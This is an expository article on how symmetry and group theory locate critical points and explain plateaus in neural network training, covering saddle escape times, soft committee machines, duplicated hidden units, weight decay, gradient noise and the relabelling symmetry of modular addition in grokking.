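# Symmetry and critical points in neural network training: what group theory predicts about optimisation and grokking, and what experiments have found

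## Why symmetry produces critical points

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training data. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Progress is often uneven, and the loss can stay almost constant for a long stretch, called a plateau, before dropping sharply. One possible cause is a nearby critical point, a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Near such a point, gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

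Many training problems have symmetries. Swapping two hidden units of a network leaves its output unchanged, and some tasks stay the same when their inputs and outputs are renamed together. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, locates some critical points of the loss before training and restricts how the loss can curve around them. Researchers have used it to try to explain plateaus, the features that networks learn, and grokking. Grokking, which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, is generalisation that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. The time between the two is the grokking delay.

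### Loss, gradient and curvature

The network's weights form a list w, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and L(w) is the loss at that point. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of L along each coordinate. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, in which the weights move with velocity −∇L(w). The weights come to rest only at points where ∇L(w) = 0, which are called critical points.

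A critical point's effect on training depends on the curvature of the loss around it, which is described by the Hessian H(w), the matrix of second derivatives of L. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive and a local maximum if all are negative. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. A strict saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue, and weights that start slightly away from it along the corresponding eigenvector move away exponentially fast. A degenerate saddle has no negative eigenvalue, and the loss decreases only through higher-order terms, so training leaves it much more slowly.

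### Groups, representations and irreps

A group is a set of elements with a rule for composing any two of them. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, three rotations (including the rotation by zero) and three reflections, form a group. Order matters in this group, since rotating and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting first. The numbers 0, 1, …, p − 1 under addition modulo p also form a group, called the cyclic group, in which order does not matter.

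A group acts on a space when each element g moves the points of the space, and the product of two elements applies their moves one after the other. If the moves are matrices, the action is a representation. Every finite group has a regular representation, which has one coordinate for each group element, and g moves the coordinate of h to the coordinate of gh. For the six symmetries of the triangle, this gives six 6 × 6 permutation matrices.

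Most representations can be split into smaller ones by a change of basis that puts all the matrices into the same block-diagonal form. A representation that can't be split this way is called an irreducible representation, or irrep. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) works through the symmetry group of the triangle, which has two one-dimensional irreps and one two-dimensional irrep. The regular representation contains each one-dimensional irrep once and the two-dimensional irrep twice, for a total of six dimensions (1 + 1 + 2 + 2). For the cyclic group, the irreps are the functions g ↦ e^(2πikg/p), one for each frequency k from 0 to p − 1, so splitting the regular representation is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform. With real numbers, the frequencies k and p − k combine into a cosine and a sine, which form a two-dimensional block in which adding 1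 is a rotation by 2πk/p.

### The gradient at a symmetric point

Suppose a group G acts on the weights by orthogonal matrices, those that preserve lengths. Permutations of the coordinates and sign flips are of this kind. Suppose also that the action leaves the loss alone: L(gw) = L(w) for every g in G and every w. Differentiating both sides with respect to w, and using the fact that the transpose of an orthogonal matrix is its inverse, gives

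∇L(gw) = g∇L(w).

Moving the weights by g also moves the gradient by g, so ∇L(gw) = g∇L(w). If every element g of G leaves w unchanged, then gw = w and the equation becomes ∇L(w) = g∇L(w) for every g, so G leaves the gradient unchanged too. The weight settings that G leaves unchanged form a flat subspace through the origin, called the fixed subspace of G. The gradient at any point in the fixed subspace therefore also lies in that subspace.

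Gradient flow that starts in the fixed subspace never leaves it, because the gradient at every point of the subspace lies within the subspace. The same holds for gradient descent with finite steps. It also follows that any critical point of the loss restricted to the fixed subspace is a critical point of the full loss. At such a point, the full gradient has no component inside the subspace, yet it lies inside the subspace, so it must be zero. Palais (1979) named this fact and gave a general proof in *The Principle of Symmetric Criticality*. Physicists had relied on it for decades without comment, for instance when they looked for solutions of a rotationally symmetric field theory by considering only rotationally symmetric fields.

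Symmetry reduces the search for critical points from thousands of weights to the few numbers that describe a symmetric setting. If the fixed subspace is a single point, that point must be critical. The argument works for every subgroup of G, and a smaller subgroup has a larger fixed subspace. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, add that every fixed subspace contains at least one critical point if the region where the loss is at or below any given value is always closed and bounded. Under that condition, the loss restricted to the subspace has to reach a minimum. Weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared length of w, ensures this condition for any continuous, non-negative loss, and it respects the symmetry because orthogonal matrices preserve length.

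Orthogonality is needed, as Palais shows with a counterexample in the plane. The shear (q, p) ↦ (q + tp, p) leaves the function f(q, p) = p unchanged for every t. The points that all shears leave in place form the line p = 0. Since f is zero along this line, every point on it is critical for the restricted function, but none is critical for f itself, which has slope 1 in the p direction everywhere. Neural networks also have non-orthogonal symmetries. With the ReLU activation, which outputs max(0, x), one can multiply the weights into a hidden unit by a positive number and divide the weights out of it by the same number without changing the network's output. Arjevani and Field show that this rescaling symmetry instead yields a conservation law, under which gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared lengths of the incoming and outgoing weights constant. The choice of optimiser also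 matters, because Adam, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, respects permutations and sign flips but not general rotations.

### Why curvatures repeat

Differentiating once more gives H(gw) = gH(w)g⁻¹, where H is the Hessian. At a point that the group leaves unchanged, this becomes gH = Hg, so the Hessian commutes with every element of the group. If v is an eigenvector with curvature λ, then H(gv) = gHv = λgv, so gv is an eigenvector with the same curvature. The group therefore maps each eigenspace to itself, which makes each eigenspace a representation of the group. Each one is a direct sum of irreps, so if an eigenspace contains an irrep of dimension m, its curvature occurs at least m times.

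*Symmetry & Critical Points* (Arjevani, 2024) uses the group of all permutations of d coordinates as an illustration. A d × d Hessian that commutes with every permutation has the same number α in every diagonal entry and the same number β everywhere else. Its eigenvalue α + (d − 1)β occurs once, for the direction in which all coordinates change by the same amount. Its other eigenvalue, α − β, occurs d − 1 times. There are therefore at most two distinct curvatures, however large d is. Symmetry does not determine α and β, which must be calculated from the loss.

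Because the Hessian commutes with the symmetry, it also has no entries that mix the fixed subspace with the directions perpendicular to it. Ziyin (2023) proves this in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* for losses with a reflection symmetry, where the fixed subspace is the mirror. Close to the mirror, motion along it and motion away from it are independent to leading order, so one can study whether training will break the symmetry by looking only at the Hessian's block for the perpendicular directions.

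### A loss with two weights, and one with three

The smallest useful example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and no activation function, which has to learn to multiply by 1. It has two weights, a and b, and its loss is

L(a, b) = ½(1 − ab)².

Flipping both signs, (a, b) ↦ (−a, −b), leaves the product ab unchanged. The origin is the only point fixed by this flip, so it is a critical point, and the slopes, −b(1 − ab) and −a(1 − ab), are indeed both zero there. Swapping the two weights is another symmetry. The Hessian at the origin must commute with the swap, so its eigenvectors can be taken to be (1, 1) and (1, −1). The second derivatives give a curvature of −1 along (1, 1) and +1 along (1, −1), so the origin is a strict saddle. Ziyin finds the same pair of eigenvectors for every hidden unit of a tanh network of any width when all its weights are zero.

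Each of these diagonals is the fixed subspace of a symmetry. The swap leaves the line a = b unchanged, and the swap combined with the sign flip leaves a = −b unchanged. On the first line the loss is ½(1 − a²)², with a peak at the origin and minima at a = 1 and a = −1. On the second it is ½(1 + a²)², whose only minimum is the origin. Gradient flow that starts exactly on a = −b therefore stays on that line and ends at the saddle, where the loss is ½, even though other weights give zero loss. A random start has zero probability of landing exactly on the line, but it can land close to it, and then the sum a + b has to grow from a small value before the loss can fall below ½.

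The time this growth takes depends on the order of the saddle. If both weights start at a small value ε, the swap symmetry keeps them equal, and their common value w obeys dw/dt = w(1 − w²). While w is small, it grows like εeᵗ, so it reaches a size comparable to 1 in a time of about ln(1/ε).

With three weights in a chain, the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Flipping the signs of any two weights is a symmetry, and the origin is the only point that all these flips leave unchanged, so it is again a critical point. The flips force the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian there to be zero, and permuting the weights makes the diagonal entries equal. Calculation shows that the diagonal entries are also zero, so the critical point is degenerate. It is a saddle because the loss near the origin is ½ − abc plus smaller terms, which falls if all three weights turn positive and rises if all three turn negative.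 Under gradient flow from a = b = c = ε, with ε small and positive, the weights stay equal and their common value w obeys dw/dt = w²(1 − w³), so escaping the saddle takes a time of about 1/ε.

| Starting size ε | Two weights: about ln(1/ε) | Three weights: about 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that these laws hold beyond the toy case. They studied networks with smooth activations such as tanh, trained by gradient flow on the squared error, in which the first r layers start at scale ε and the others at ordinary size. The escape time does not depend on ε when r = 1, grows like ln(1/ε) when r = 2, and grows like ε^−(r−2) when r is 3 or more. Total depth affects only the constant factor. In simulations with r from 1 to 6, they fitted that constant at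 the smallest starting scale for each r, and the resulting predictions closely matched the escape times at the other scales. The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the linear correlation between input and target, which the theorem requires to be nonzero. The law therefore does not apply directly to addition modulo p, a standard task in grokking research, because one of the two numbers alone carries no information about the sum and the linear correlation is zero.

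Whether training begins near such a saddle depends on the size of the initial weights. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) analysed networks without activation functions, of width n, whose random initial weights have variance n^−γ. Wide networks start close to a saddle if γ is above 1, but close to a global minimum and far from any saddle if γ is below 1. When Jacot and colleagues trained a four-layer network of width 100 from small initial weights to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, the loss showed three plateaus, one for each saddle that the weights passed. They proved the passage from the first saddle to the second and conjectured the rest. Symmetric saddles can therefore explain plateaus in networks with small initial weights, but they are a much weaker explanation when the initial weights are large.

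Weight decay can turn a saddle at a symmetric point into a minimum. Adding γ(a² + b²) to the two-weight loss, where γ is now the strength of the decay, raises both curvatures at the origin by 2γ, so the saddle there becomes a minimum once γ exceeds ½. Ziyin proves more generally that, for any reflection symmetry, strong enough weight decay puts every minimum on the mirror. Ziyin also shows that noise can draw the weights to a symmetric point. Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because it computes each step from a small batch of examples, and with a large learning rate this noise can pull the weights into a strict saddle that noiseless descent would leave.

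### What kind of critical point, and which ones are missing

Nothing in the symmetry argument determines whether a symmetric critical point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. In the two-weight loss the origin is a minimum of the loss restricted to one line, a maximum of the loss restricted to the other, and a saddle of the whole. Arjevani has an example in which all three kinds occur together:

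h(x, y) = x⁴ + x²y² + y⁴ − 2x² − 2y².

Swapping x and y, or flipping the sign of either, leaves h unchanged, and these moves generate a group of eight elements. The origin is the only point fixed by the whole group, so it is critical. The sign flip of y fixes the line y = 0, where h is x⁴ − 2x², with further critical points at x = ±1. The swap fixes the line x = y, where h is 3x⁴ − 4x², with further critical points at x = ±√(2/3). Applying the other group elements to these points gives all nine critical points of h, so solving two one-variable problems is enough to find them. The second derivatives determine their types. The origin is a maximum with curvature −4 in every direction, and the curvature there must be equal in every direction because the group acts irreducibly on the plane. The four points on the axes are saddles and the four on the diagonals are minima.

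A loss can also have critical points with no symmetry. Every point of the curve ab = 1 is a global minimum of the two-weight loss. The swap leaves (1, 1) and (−1, −1) unchanged, but the swap, the sign flip and their combination all move (2, ½), so a search of the subspaces fixed by those symmetries would miss it. If a loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere, its minimum must be symmetric, because the symmetries would map an asymmetric minimum to other minima and a strictly convex function has only one. Neural network losses are not convex, but a weaker result holds near symmetric critical points. Arjevani has proved that, for typical functions with certain permutation symmetries, the neighbouring critical points lose only part of the symmetry.

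### Weight symmetry and task symmetry

A neural network's loss can be symmetric because of the network or because of the task. A weight symmetry is a change of weights that leaves the network's output the same on every possible input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the common ones. In any network, one can swap two hidden units in the same layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. In a tanh network one can flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit, and in a ReLU network one can rescale them as described above. These symmetries hold for every possible training example separately, so noise from small batches cannot break them. Arjevani and Field note that two hidden units with identical weights must therefore stay identical throughout training.

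A task symmetry is a relabelling of inputs and outputs that leaves the task unchanged. The corresponding change of weights alters what the network computes, and the loss stays the same only because the data are symmetric. *Noether* (2021) gives a short derivation for rotations. Suppose the first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W. Replacing W by WQ, where Q is a rotation, has the same effect on the output as rotating every input by Q. If the rotation leaves the training set unchanged, including the targets, the loss is unchanged too. For this argument to work, some change of weights must have the same effect as the relabelling, and the training set as a whole must be symmetric. A small batch drawn from a symmetric training set usually is not symmetric.

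On symmetric data, the fixed subspace contains the weight settings that make every layer equivariant, meaning that transforming a layer's input transforms its output in the corresponding way. *Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors et al., 2023) showed that, under a compatibility condition on the layers, a network that starts equivariant stays equivariant during gradient flow on symmetrised data, and that it has the same critical points among these settings as a network that is equivariant by design. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) proves that a point that is stable for the unrestricted network is also stable for the equivariant one. The converse can fail because the unrestricted network's weights can also move away from the point in directions that break equivariance.

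Data symmetry constrains the path of training far less when training starts from random weights, which are almost never symmetric. In *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026) looked for quantities that gradient flow conserves on symmetric data but not on arbitrary data. They proved that, apart from exceptional starting points, there are none for finite symmetry groups and a broad class of classification losses, including the logistic loss. With the squared error, new conserved quantities can appear in certain architectures, including linear and polynomial networks.

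### The relabelling symmetry of modular addition

Addition modulo p is the standard task for experiments on grokking. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to name c, the remainder of a + b after division by p. The correct triples (a, b, c) have the symmetry

(a, b, c) → (a + s, b + t, c + s + t),

for any shifts s and t, with all sums taken modulo p. There are p² such relabellings, and they form a group.

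The relabellings act on the weights by permuting rows of matrices. Suppose the network stores a row E_a of an embedding matrix E for each possible first input a, and a row F_b of an embedding matrix F for each second input b. Its hidden layers turn E_a and F_b into a vector h(E_a, F_b), and the score for answer c is the inner product of that vector with row U_c of an output matrix U. A relabelling moves row a of E to position a + s, row b of F to position b + t, and row c of U to position c + s + t, and leaves the hidden layers unchanged. On the input (a + s, b + t), the new network gives answer c + s + t the same score that the old network gave answer c on (a, b). The new network generally computes a different function, but its errors over the whole table are the old errors in a different order, so the total loss is the same. Since permuting rows is an orthogonal transformation, the symmetric-criticality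 argument applies. If the network uses one embedding for both inputs, only the relabellings with s = t remain.

In the fixed subspace of the full group, the rows of E are all equal to one another, and the same holds for F and U. Every answer therefore gets the same score on every input, so the weights have to break this symmetry for the network to learn anything. The usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, is ln p everywhere in this subspace. Because the restricted loss is constant, every point in the subspace is a critical point of the full loss.

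A network that is changed by the task symmetry alone can still be unchanged by combinations of task symmetry and weight symmetry. Suppose the hidden units' weights, read across the p inputs, are cosine waves of a single frequency, with phases spaced evenly at multiples of 1/p of a full turn. A relabelling shifts each wave onto the position of another unit's wave, and swapping hidden units can then undo the change. Frequencies arise more generally because the shifts act on each column of E, a list of p numbers with one per group element, by the regular representation, which splits into the Fourier frequencies.

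For other groups, the task is to fill in the multiplication table, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) states the task's symmetry in the same form. Multiplying the first input by g on the left and the second by h on the right turns the answer ab into g(ab)h. Modular addition is the commutative case. The symmetry also limits what a network can do without learning new features. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that kernel methods, whose features stay fixed during training, need a constant fraction of the whole table to generalise on modular addition.

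All of this assumes that the training set contains the full table. For p = 3 the table has nine entries:

| a + b mod 3 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **a = 1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **a = 2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The relabelling with s = 1 and t = 0 moves each row of the table down by one place, moves the last row to the top, and adds 1 to every answer. The result is the same table. If the entry for a = 2, b = 2 is deleted from the training set, this relabelling moves the entry for a = 1, b = 2 into the gap and moves the gap to a = 0, b = 2, where the training set has an entry. The loss on the remaining eight entries is therefore no longer invariant under the relabelling. All eight nontrivial relabellings move the gap, so deleting one entry removes all eight symmetries. Deleting more entries can remove fewer symmetries if the deleted entries form a pattern. For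 example, without the three entries on the diagonal, the loss is still invariant under the relabellings with s = t.

Random deletions in a large table leave no such pattern. When p is prime, each non-trivial relabelling sorts the p² entries into cycles of length p, and it remains a symmetry of the training loss only if the training set contains each cycle completely or not at all. Grokking experiments must hold back part of the table to test generalisation. Jeong and colleagues train on a random 40 per cent of the entries, so their training loss almost certainly has none of the non-trivial relabelling symmetries of the full task.

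## Interchangeable hidden units and the plateau before they specialise

Swapping hidden units leaves the loss unchanged for any training set, whereas the relabelling symmetry of modular addition is broken when entries are deleted from the training set. By symmetric criticality, this swap symmetry gives critical points at which some units are copies of one another. Near such a point, the network behaves much like a narrower one, and the loss can stay flat until the copies start to differ, or specialise.

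### The soft committee machine

The classic model of this plateau has two networks. A fixed teacher network supplies the correct outputs, and a student network of the same form learns to reproduce them. In 1995 Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed the case in which both are soft committee machines, two-layer networks whose output weights all equal 1. For an input ξ with N components, the outputs are

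student: g(J₁·ξ) + … + g(J_K·ξ)

teacher: g(B₁·ξ) + … + g(B_M·ξ)

The vectors J_i and B_n are the incoming weights of the hidden units, and g(x) = erf(x/√2) is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Training changes only the student's vectors. Each training step uses a new random input and takes one gradient step on half the squared difference between the two outputs, with learning rate η.

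The analysis replaces the weights with overlaps. R_in = J_i·B_n measures how closely student unit i resembles teacher unit n, and Q_ik = J_i·J_k compares two student units in the same way. If N is large, the signals reaching the hidden units have a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariances are these overlaps, so the overlaps determine the average error on new inputs. As N goes to infinity, the overlaps also obey a closed set of differential equations, in which the time α is the number of examples divided by N. With three hidden units in each network, 15 changing overlaps replace 3N weights.

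Saad and Solla solved the equations numerically for K = M = 3 and η = 0.1, with teacher vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. The error fell quickly to a plateau, stayed there for a long time, and then dropped towards zero. On the plateau, every student unit overlapped equally with every teacher unit. The drop began when each student unit started to align with a different teacher unit.

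Symmetry is enough to locate this plateau. If the inputs are Gaussian and K = M, the average error stays the same when one swaps student units, permutes the teacher's directions, or rotates the space perpendicular to those directions. The only student weights that all these moves leave unchanged have the form J_i = r(B₁ + … + B_K), with the same number r for every unit. Setting the derivative of the error with respect to r to zero gives r² = 1/(K(2K − 1)). This is the fixed point that Saad and Solla found from their equations for small learning rates, and the error there is

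(K/π) [π/6 − K arcsin(1/(2K))].

For K = 3 the error is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student whose weights are all zero. The student has therefore learned most of the task by the time it reaches the plateau, but only the part that identical units can represent.

The point is a minimum with respect to r but a strict saddle of the full error. The error falls if a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit grows while its overlaps with the others shrink by the same total amount. Saad and Solla calculated that such a difference grows by a factor of e whenever ηα increases by

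τ = (π/2K) (2K − 1)^(1/2) (2K + 1)^(3/2),

which is about 21.7 for K = 3 and approaches 2πK for large K. The changes to R that leave every row sum and every column sum fixed form an irrep of dimension (K − 1)², so all of them grow at this same rate.

An initial difference of size δ therefore produces a plateau lasting about α = (τ/η) ln(1/δ). This is the same logarithmic law as in the two-weight network, and it explains why tiny differences between the initial weights set the time of escape. Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps between different vectors from the range 0 to 10⁻¹², which gives a plateau of roughly 6,000 examples per input component. Random vectors in N dimensions typically have overlaps of about 1/√N. For N = 1,000, the formula gives a plateau about one eighth as long, so the choice of starting point accounts for much of the plateau in their curves. A larger learning rate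 also shortens the plateau, but it slightly raises the error because the student vectors then keep random components outside the teacher's directions.

These curves come from solving equations for infinitely many inputs, not from training networks. Ahr and Biehl, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, later simulated stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set and observed the plateaus. Their equilibrium theory matched the plateau states quantitatively when the learning rate was small. The theory also predicts a sharp transition from unspecialised to specialised students at a critical training-set size, so too little data can keep the units alike, as a symmetric start can.

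### Splitting one unit into two

If the output weights can also change, each critical point of a small network becomes a whole line of critical points in a larger one. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, proved this for any differentiable loss and any training set. Take a network with a single output, f(x) = Σ_j v_j φ(w_j·x), and let e_n be the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the output. At a critical point, every hidden unit satisfies

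Σ_n e_n φ(w_j·x_n) = 0 and v_j Σ_n e_n φ′(w_j·x_n) x_n = 0.

We can now split one unit, with incoming weights w and output weight v, into two units that both have incoming weights w and have output weights λv and (1 − λ)v. Their contributions add up to that of the original unit, so the network's output and all the e_n stay the same. The slope of the loss with respect to either new output weight is the first sum, which is zero. The slopes with respect to the two sets of incoming weights are λ and 1 − λ times the second expression, which is also zero. Every real value of λ therefore gives a critical point, and these points form a line on which the loss is constant.

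Swapping the two copies exchanges λ and 1 − λ, so only the midpoint, λ = ½, lies in the fixed subspace of the swap. Symmetric criticality therefore shows only that the midpoint is critical. The calculation above shows that the rest of the line is critical too.

To find out whether these points are minima or saddles, move the two copies apart, giving them incoming weights w + (1 − λ)d and w − λd. The first-order effects on the output cancel, and to second order the loss changes by

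½ λ(1 − λ) dᵀA d, where A = v Σ_n e_n φ″(w·x_n) x_n x_nᵀ.

Suppose that the small network is at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction. Fukumizu and Amari showed that the type then depends on A and λ:

| Eigenvalues of A | λ between 0 and 1 | λ below 0 or above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | local minima | saddles |
| All negative | saddles | local minima |
| Some of each sign | saddles | saddles |

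With one input and no bias terms, A is a single number, so unless it is zero, part of the line consists of local minima. The larger network can then settle at the smaller one's loss, even though it could reach a lower one. Fukumizu and Amari proposed that such lines also cause plateaus. Noise from training on one example at a time would carry the weights along the segment of minima, with no change in the loss, until they passed its end and reached the saddles. The segments are proven to exist, but this account of how training leaves them is an argument, which they illustrated with simulations of very small networks.

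Networks with several outputs are less prone to these minima. Their v is a vector, so output weight can be shifted between the copies in directions that are not parallel to v. The loss has zero curvature along such a shift alone, but the shift can interact with the separation d. The Hessian then has a 2 × 2 block with a zero on its diagonal and a nonzero off-diagonal entry f. The block's determinant is −f², so it has a negative eigenvalue. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, used this to prove that the duplicated minimum is a saddle if A has eigenvalues of both signs, or if A is positive or negative definite and the interaction is present. A network that already fits its training data perfectly is an exception, since every point on its line is a global minimum. The proof also needs a smooth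 activation, and ReLU networks can have spurious minima that require separate treatment.

### Critical points and global minima as width grows

A network with many spare units has many ways to duplicate the units of a smaller one. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, counted them. Let r* be the smallest width at which a two-layer network can reach zero loss, and assume that its solution is unique apart from swaps of units. A critical point of a narrower network, with r < r* units, extends to a network of width m by making each of the m units a copy of one of the r originals, with every original used at least once. The number of ways to do this is

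G(r, m) = Σ_{i=1}^{r} (−1)^{r−i} C(r, i) i^m,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from r. Each way gives a flat subspace of critical points with dimension m − r, and Fukumizu and Amari's line is the case m = r + 1. If the original point is a strict saddle, so is every point in the subspace.

The global minima include subspaces of the same kind, built from the r* units of the smallest perfect network. They also include subspaces in which surplus units share incoming weights and have output weights that sum to zero, so they contribute nothing. For r* = 2 and m = 3 there are 12 subspaces, six of each kind. One extra unit is enough to connect all the global minima into a single set.

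Whether critical subspaces outnumber those of the global minima depends on the number of spare units. If r* is large and the network has only h spare units, a single critical point of width r* − k produces about

(r*)^k / [2^k (h + 1)(h + 2) … (h + k)]

times as many subspaces as the global minima have. For r* = 30 and m = 31, the exact count gives a ratio of about 6.6 for a critical point of width 29 and about 30 for one of width 28. If m grows while r* stays fixed, the ratio tends to zero even after adding up the critical points of all narrower widths, provided there are not too many of them. Şimşek and colleagues therefore expect saddles to obstruct training in slightly overparameterised networks and to matter little in very wide ones.

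They tested this with a teacher of width 4 and 50 random starts for each student. Students of width 5 reached a global minimum from only a fraction of the starts, while students of width 45 did so consistently. This change with width agrees with the theory, but the number of subspaces does not explain the failures at width 5. At that width, a critical point of width 3 produces 150 subspaces, fewer than the 360 subspaces of global minima, so saddle subspaces would outnumber them only if the narrower networks had several distinct critical points. The number of subspaces also does not determine how many random starts lead towards them. A different experiment supports the description of the global minima more directly. All 50 students of width 10 reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a group whose output weights summed to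 zero.

Extra width can also lengthen the plateau. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) found that in the soft committee machine, which has fixed output weights, the plateau's length grows in proportion to the number of student units, while its height stays the same. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the width keeps the length constant. The length also depends on the logarithm of the variance of the initial overlaps, as expected if a small initial asymmetry grows exponentially.

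### Plateaus near zero weights

Training often starts from small random weights, close to the point where all units are identical because all their weights are zero. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, showed that many architectures have the same form near this point. Let w_i contain all the weights of unit i, where a unit can be a hidden unit, an attention head or a convolutional channel, and let W contain the weights of all the units. The theorem has three assumptions: permuting the units leaves the output unchanged, the output is three times continuously differentiable in the weights, and its gradient with respect to w_i is zero whenever w_i = 0. Then the output on input x is

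f_x(W) = f_x(0) + Σ_i w_iᵀ A(x) w_i + terms of third order and higher.

The assumption about the gradient removes the linear terms and the products of weights from different units. The symmetry makes the matrix A(x) the same for every unit, and architectures differ only in A(x). For a two-layer network Σ_i v_i φ(u_i·x) with φ(0) = 0, the quadratic part is φ′(0) Σ_i v_i u_i·x, which is a linear network. In an attention head, the query and key weights, which determine where it attends, enter only at fourth order, so the head initially just averages over its tokens.

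To this order, the output depends on the weights only through the matrix M = Σ_i w_i w_iᵀ. In one solvable case, the matrices A(x) share their eigenvectors and the corresponding features are uncorrelated over the training set. Under gradient flow on the squared error, the component z_k of M along eigenvector k then obeys

dz_k/dt = z_k (r_k − C_k z_k),

where r_k measures the correlation between feature k and the target, and C_k measures the strength of the feature. If r_k is positive and z_k starts at a small value ε, it grows exponentially and levels off at r_k/C_k after a time of about (1/r_k) ln(1/ε). For ε = 10⁻⁴, a feature with r_k = 1 appears at about t = 9 and one with r_k = ½ at about t = 18, with a plateau in between. A similar succession of plateaus occurs when networks learn the irreps of a group one at a time. With many features whose rates and strengths follow power laws, the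 separate drops merge into a smooth power-law decline of the loss.

Ziyin and colleagues compared this approximation with actual training for a two-layer network, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer, using gradient descent, momentum and Adam. The networks followed the approximation almost exactly when the initial weight scale was 0.01, but visibly departed from it when the scale was 0.2. The comparison used Gaussian inputs and targets generated by a quadratic form, a setup that favours the theory. The clean sequence of plateaus also comes from data constructed to meet the conditions of the solvable case. The theorem excludes ReLU units, which are not smooth at the origin. Bias terms and normalisation layers also need separate treatment.

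The quadratic form cannot describe the plateau in Saad and Solla's model either. Their student units leave a symmetric point where the weights are not zero. The units specialise because g is nonlinear, whereas the quadratic part of a two-layer network is linear. Ziyin and colleagues also observed plateaus that the quadratic form does not explain, and attributed them to the higher-order terms.

A broader hypothesis is that training moves from one degree of symmetry to another. In *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate a teacher, starting from hidden units that differed by only about 10⁻⁴. The loss dropped rapidly at the times when the distances between pairs of units passed a threshold. This is consistent with the hypothesis but does not isolate a cause, since units that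 grow from nearly zero weights to learn different features have to move apart anyway.

### How weight decay and noise make units alike

Specialisation can also reverse later in training, because weight decay favours identical units. If two units have weights θ_a and θ_b, replacing both by their average reduces the total squared length of the weights by ½‖θ_a − θ_b‖². Strong enough weight decay therefore gives the averaged pair a lower total loss. This is Ziyin's result for reflection symmetries, applied to swapping the two units. Whether the decay used in practice is strong enough depends on how much the difference between the units lowers the task loss.

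Ziyin trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, on the small labelled photographs of CIFAR-10, with and without weight decay. With weight decay, the units of the penultimate layer formed blocks with strongly correlated activity, which were rare without weight decay. This agrees with the prediction, but the experiment varied only the weight decay and left the permutation symmetry in place.

Noise can have the same effect without any weight decay. Let s be a small difference between two units in one direction, and let h be the curvature of the loss in that direction on a particular batch of examples. One step of stochastic gradient descent multiplies s by 1 − ηh. The long-run behaviour of s depends on the average of ln|1 − ηh|, and expanding this for small η shows that s shrinks towards zero if

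η > −2E[h]/E[h²],

where E denotes the average over batches. Suppose that h is equally likely to be 3 or −4. Its average is −½, so the symmetric point is a saddle, and gradient descent on the full data would make s grow. With η = 0.1, however, the two possible multipliers are 0.7 and 1.4. Their product is 0.98, so s typically shrinks by 2 per cent every two steps. With η = 0.05 the product is 1.02 and s grows.

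Ziyin's clearest experiment on noise involves a rotation symmetry, not a swap. When stochastic gradient descent factorised a 200-dimensional matrix without weight decay, strong gradient noise led to solutions of lower rank, as the theory predicts. Adding a residual connection, which removes the rotation symmetry, kept the solutions at full rank. This control links the collapse to the symmetry much more firmly than the ResNet18 comparison. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) applies the same idea to training by removing the discrete symmetries of the loss, so that weight decay no longer favours the collapsed states.

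Noise alone is often not enough to keep whole units together, because they can differ in many directions. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, derived a condition under which units that come close together are likely to stay together. Noise that is equally strong in every direction in which two units can differ satisfies this condition by itself only when there is a single such direction. With more directions, the slope of the loss or weight decay also has to pull the units together. They looked for the predicted succession of mergers in small networks trained on tables and images and in a transformer trained on modular arithmetic, and found it with varying statistical support. Under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the decay helped to drive the mergers.

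## A ReLU network learning a sum of identical units

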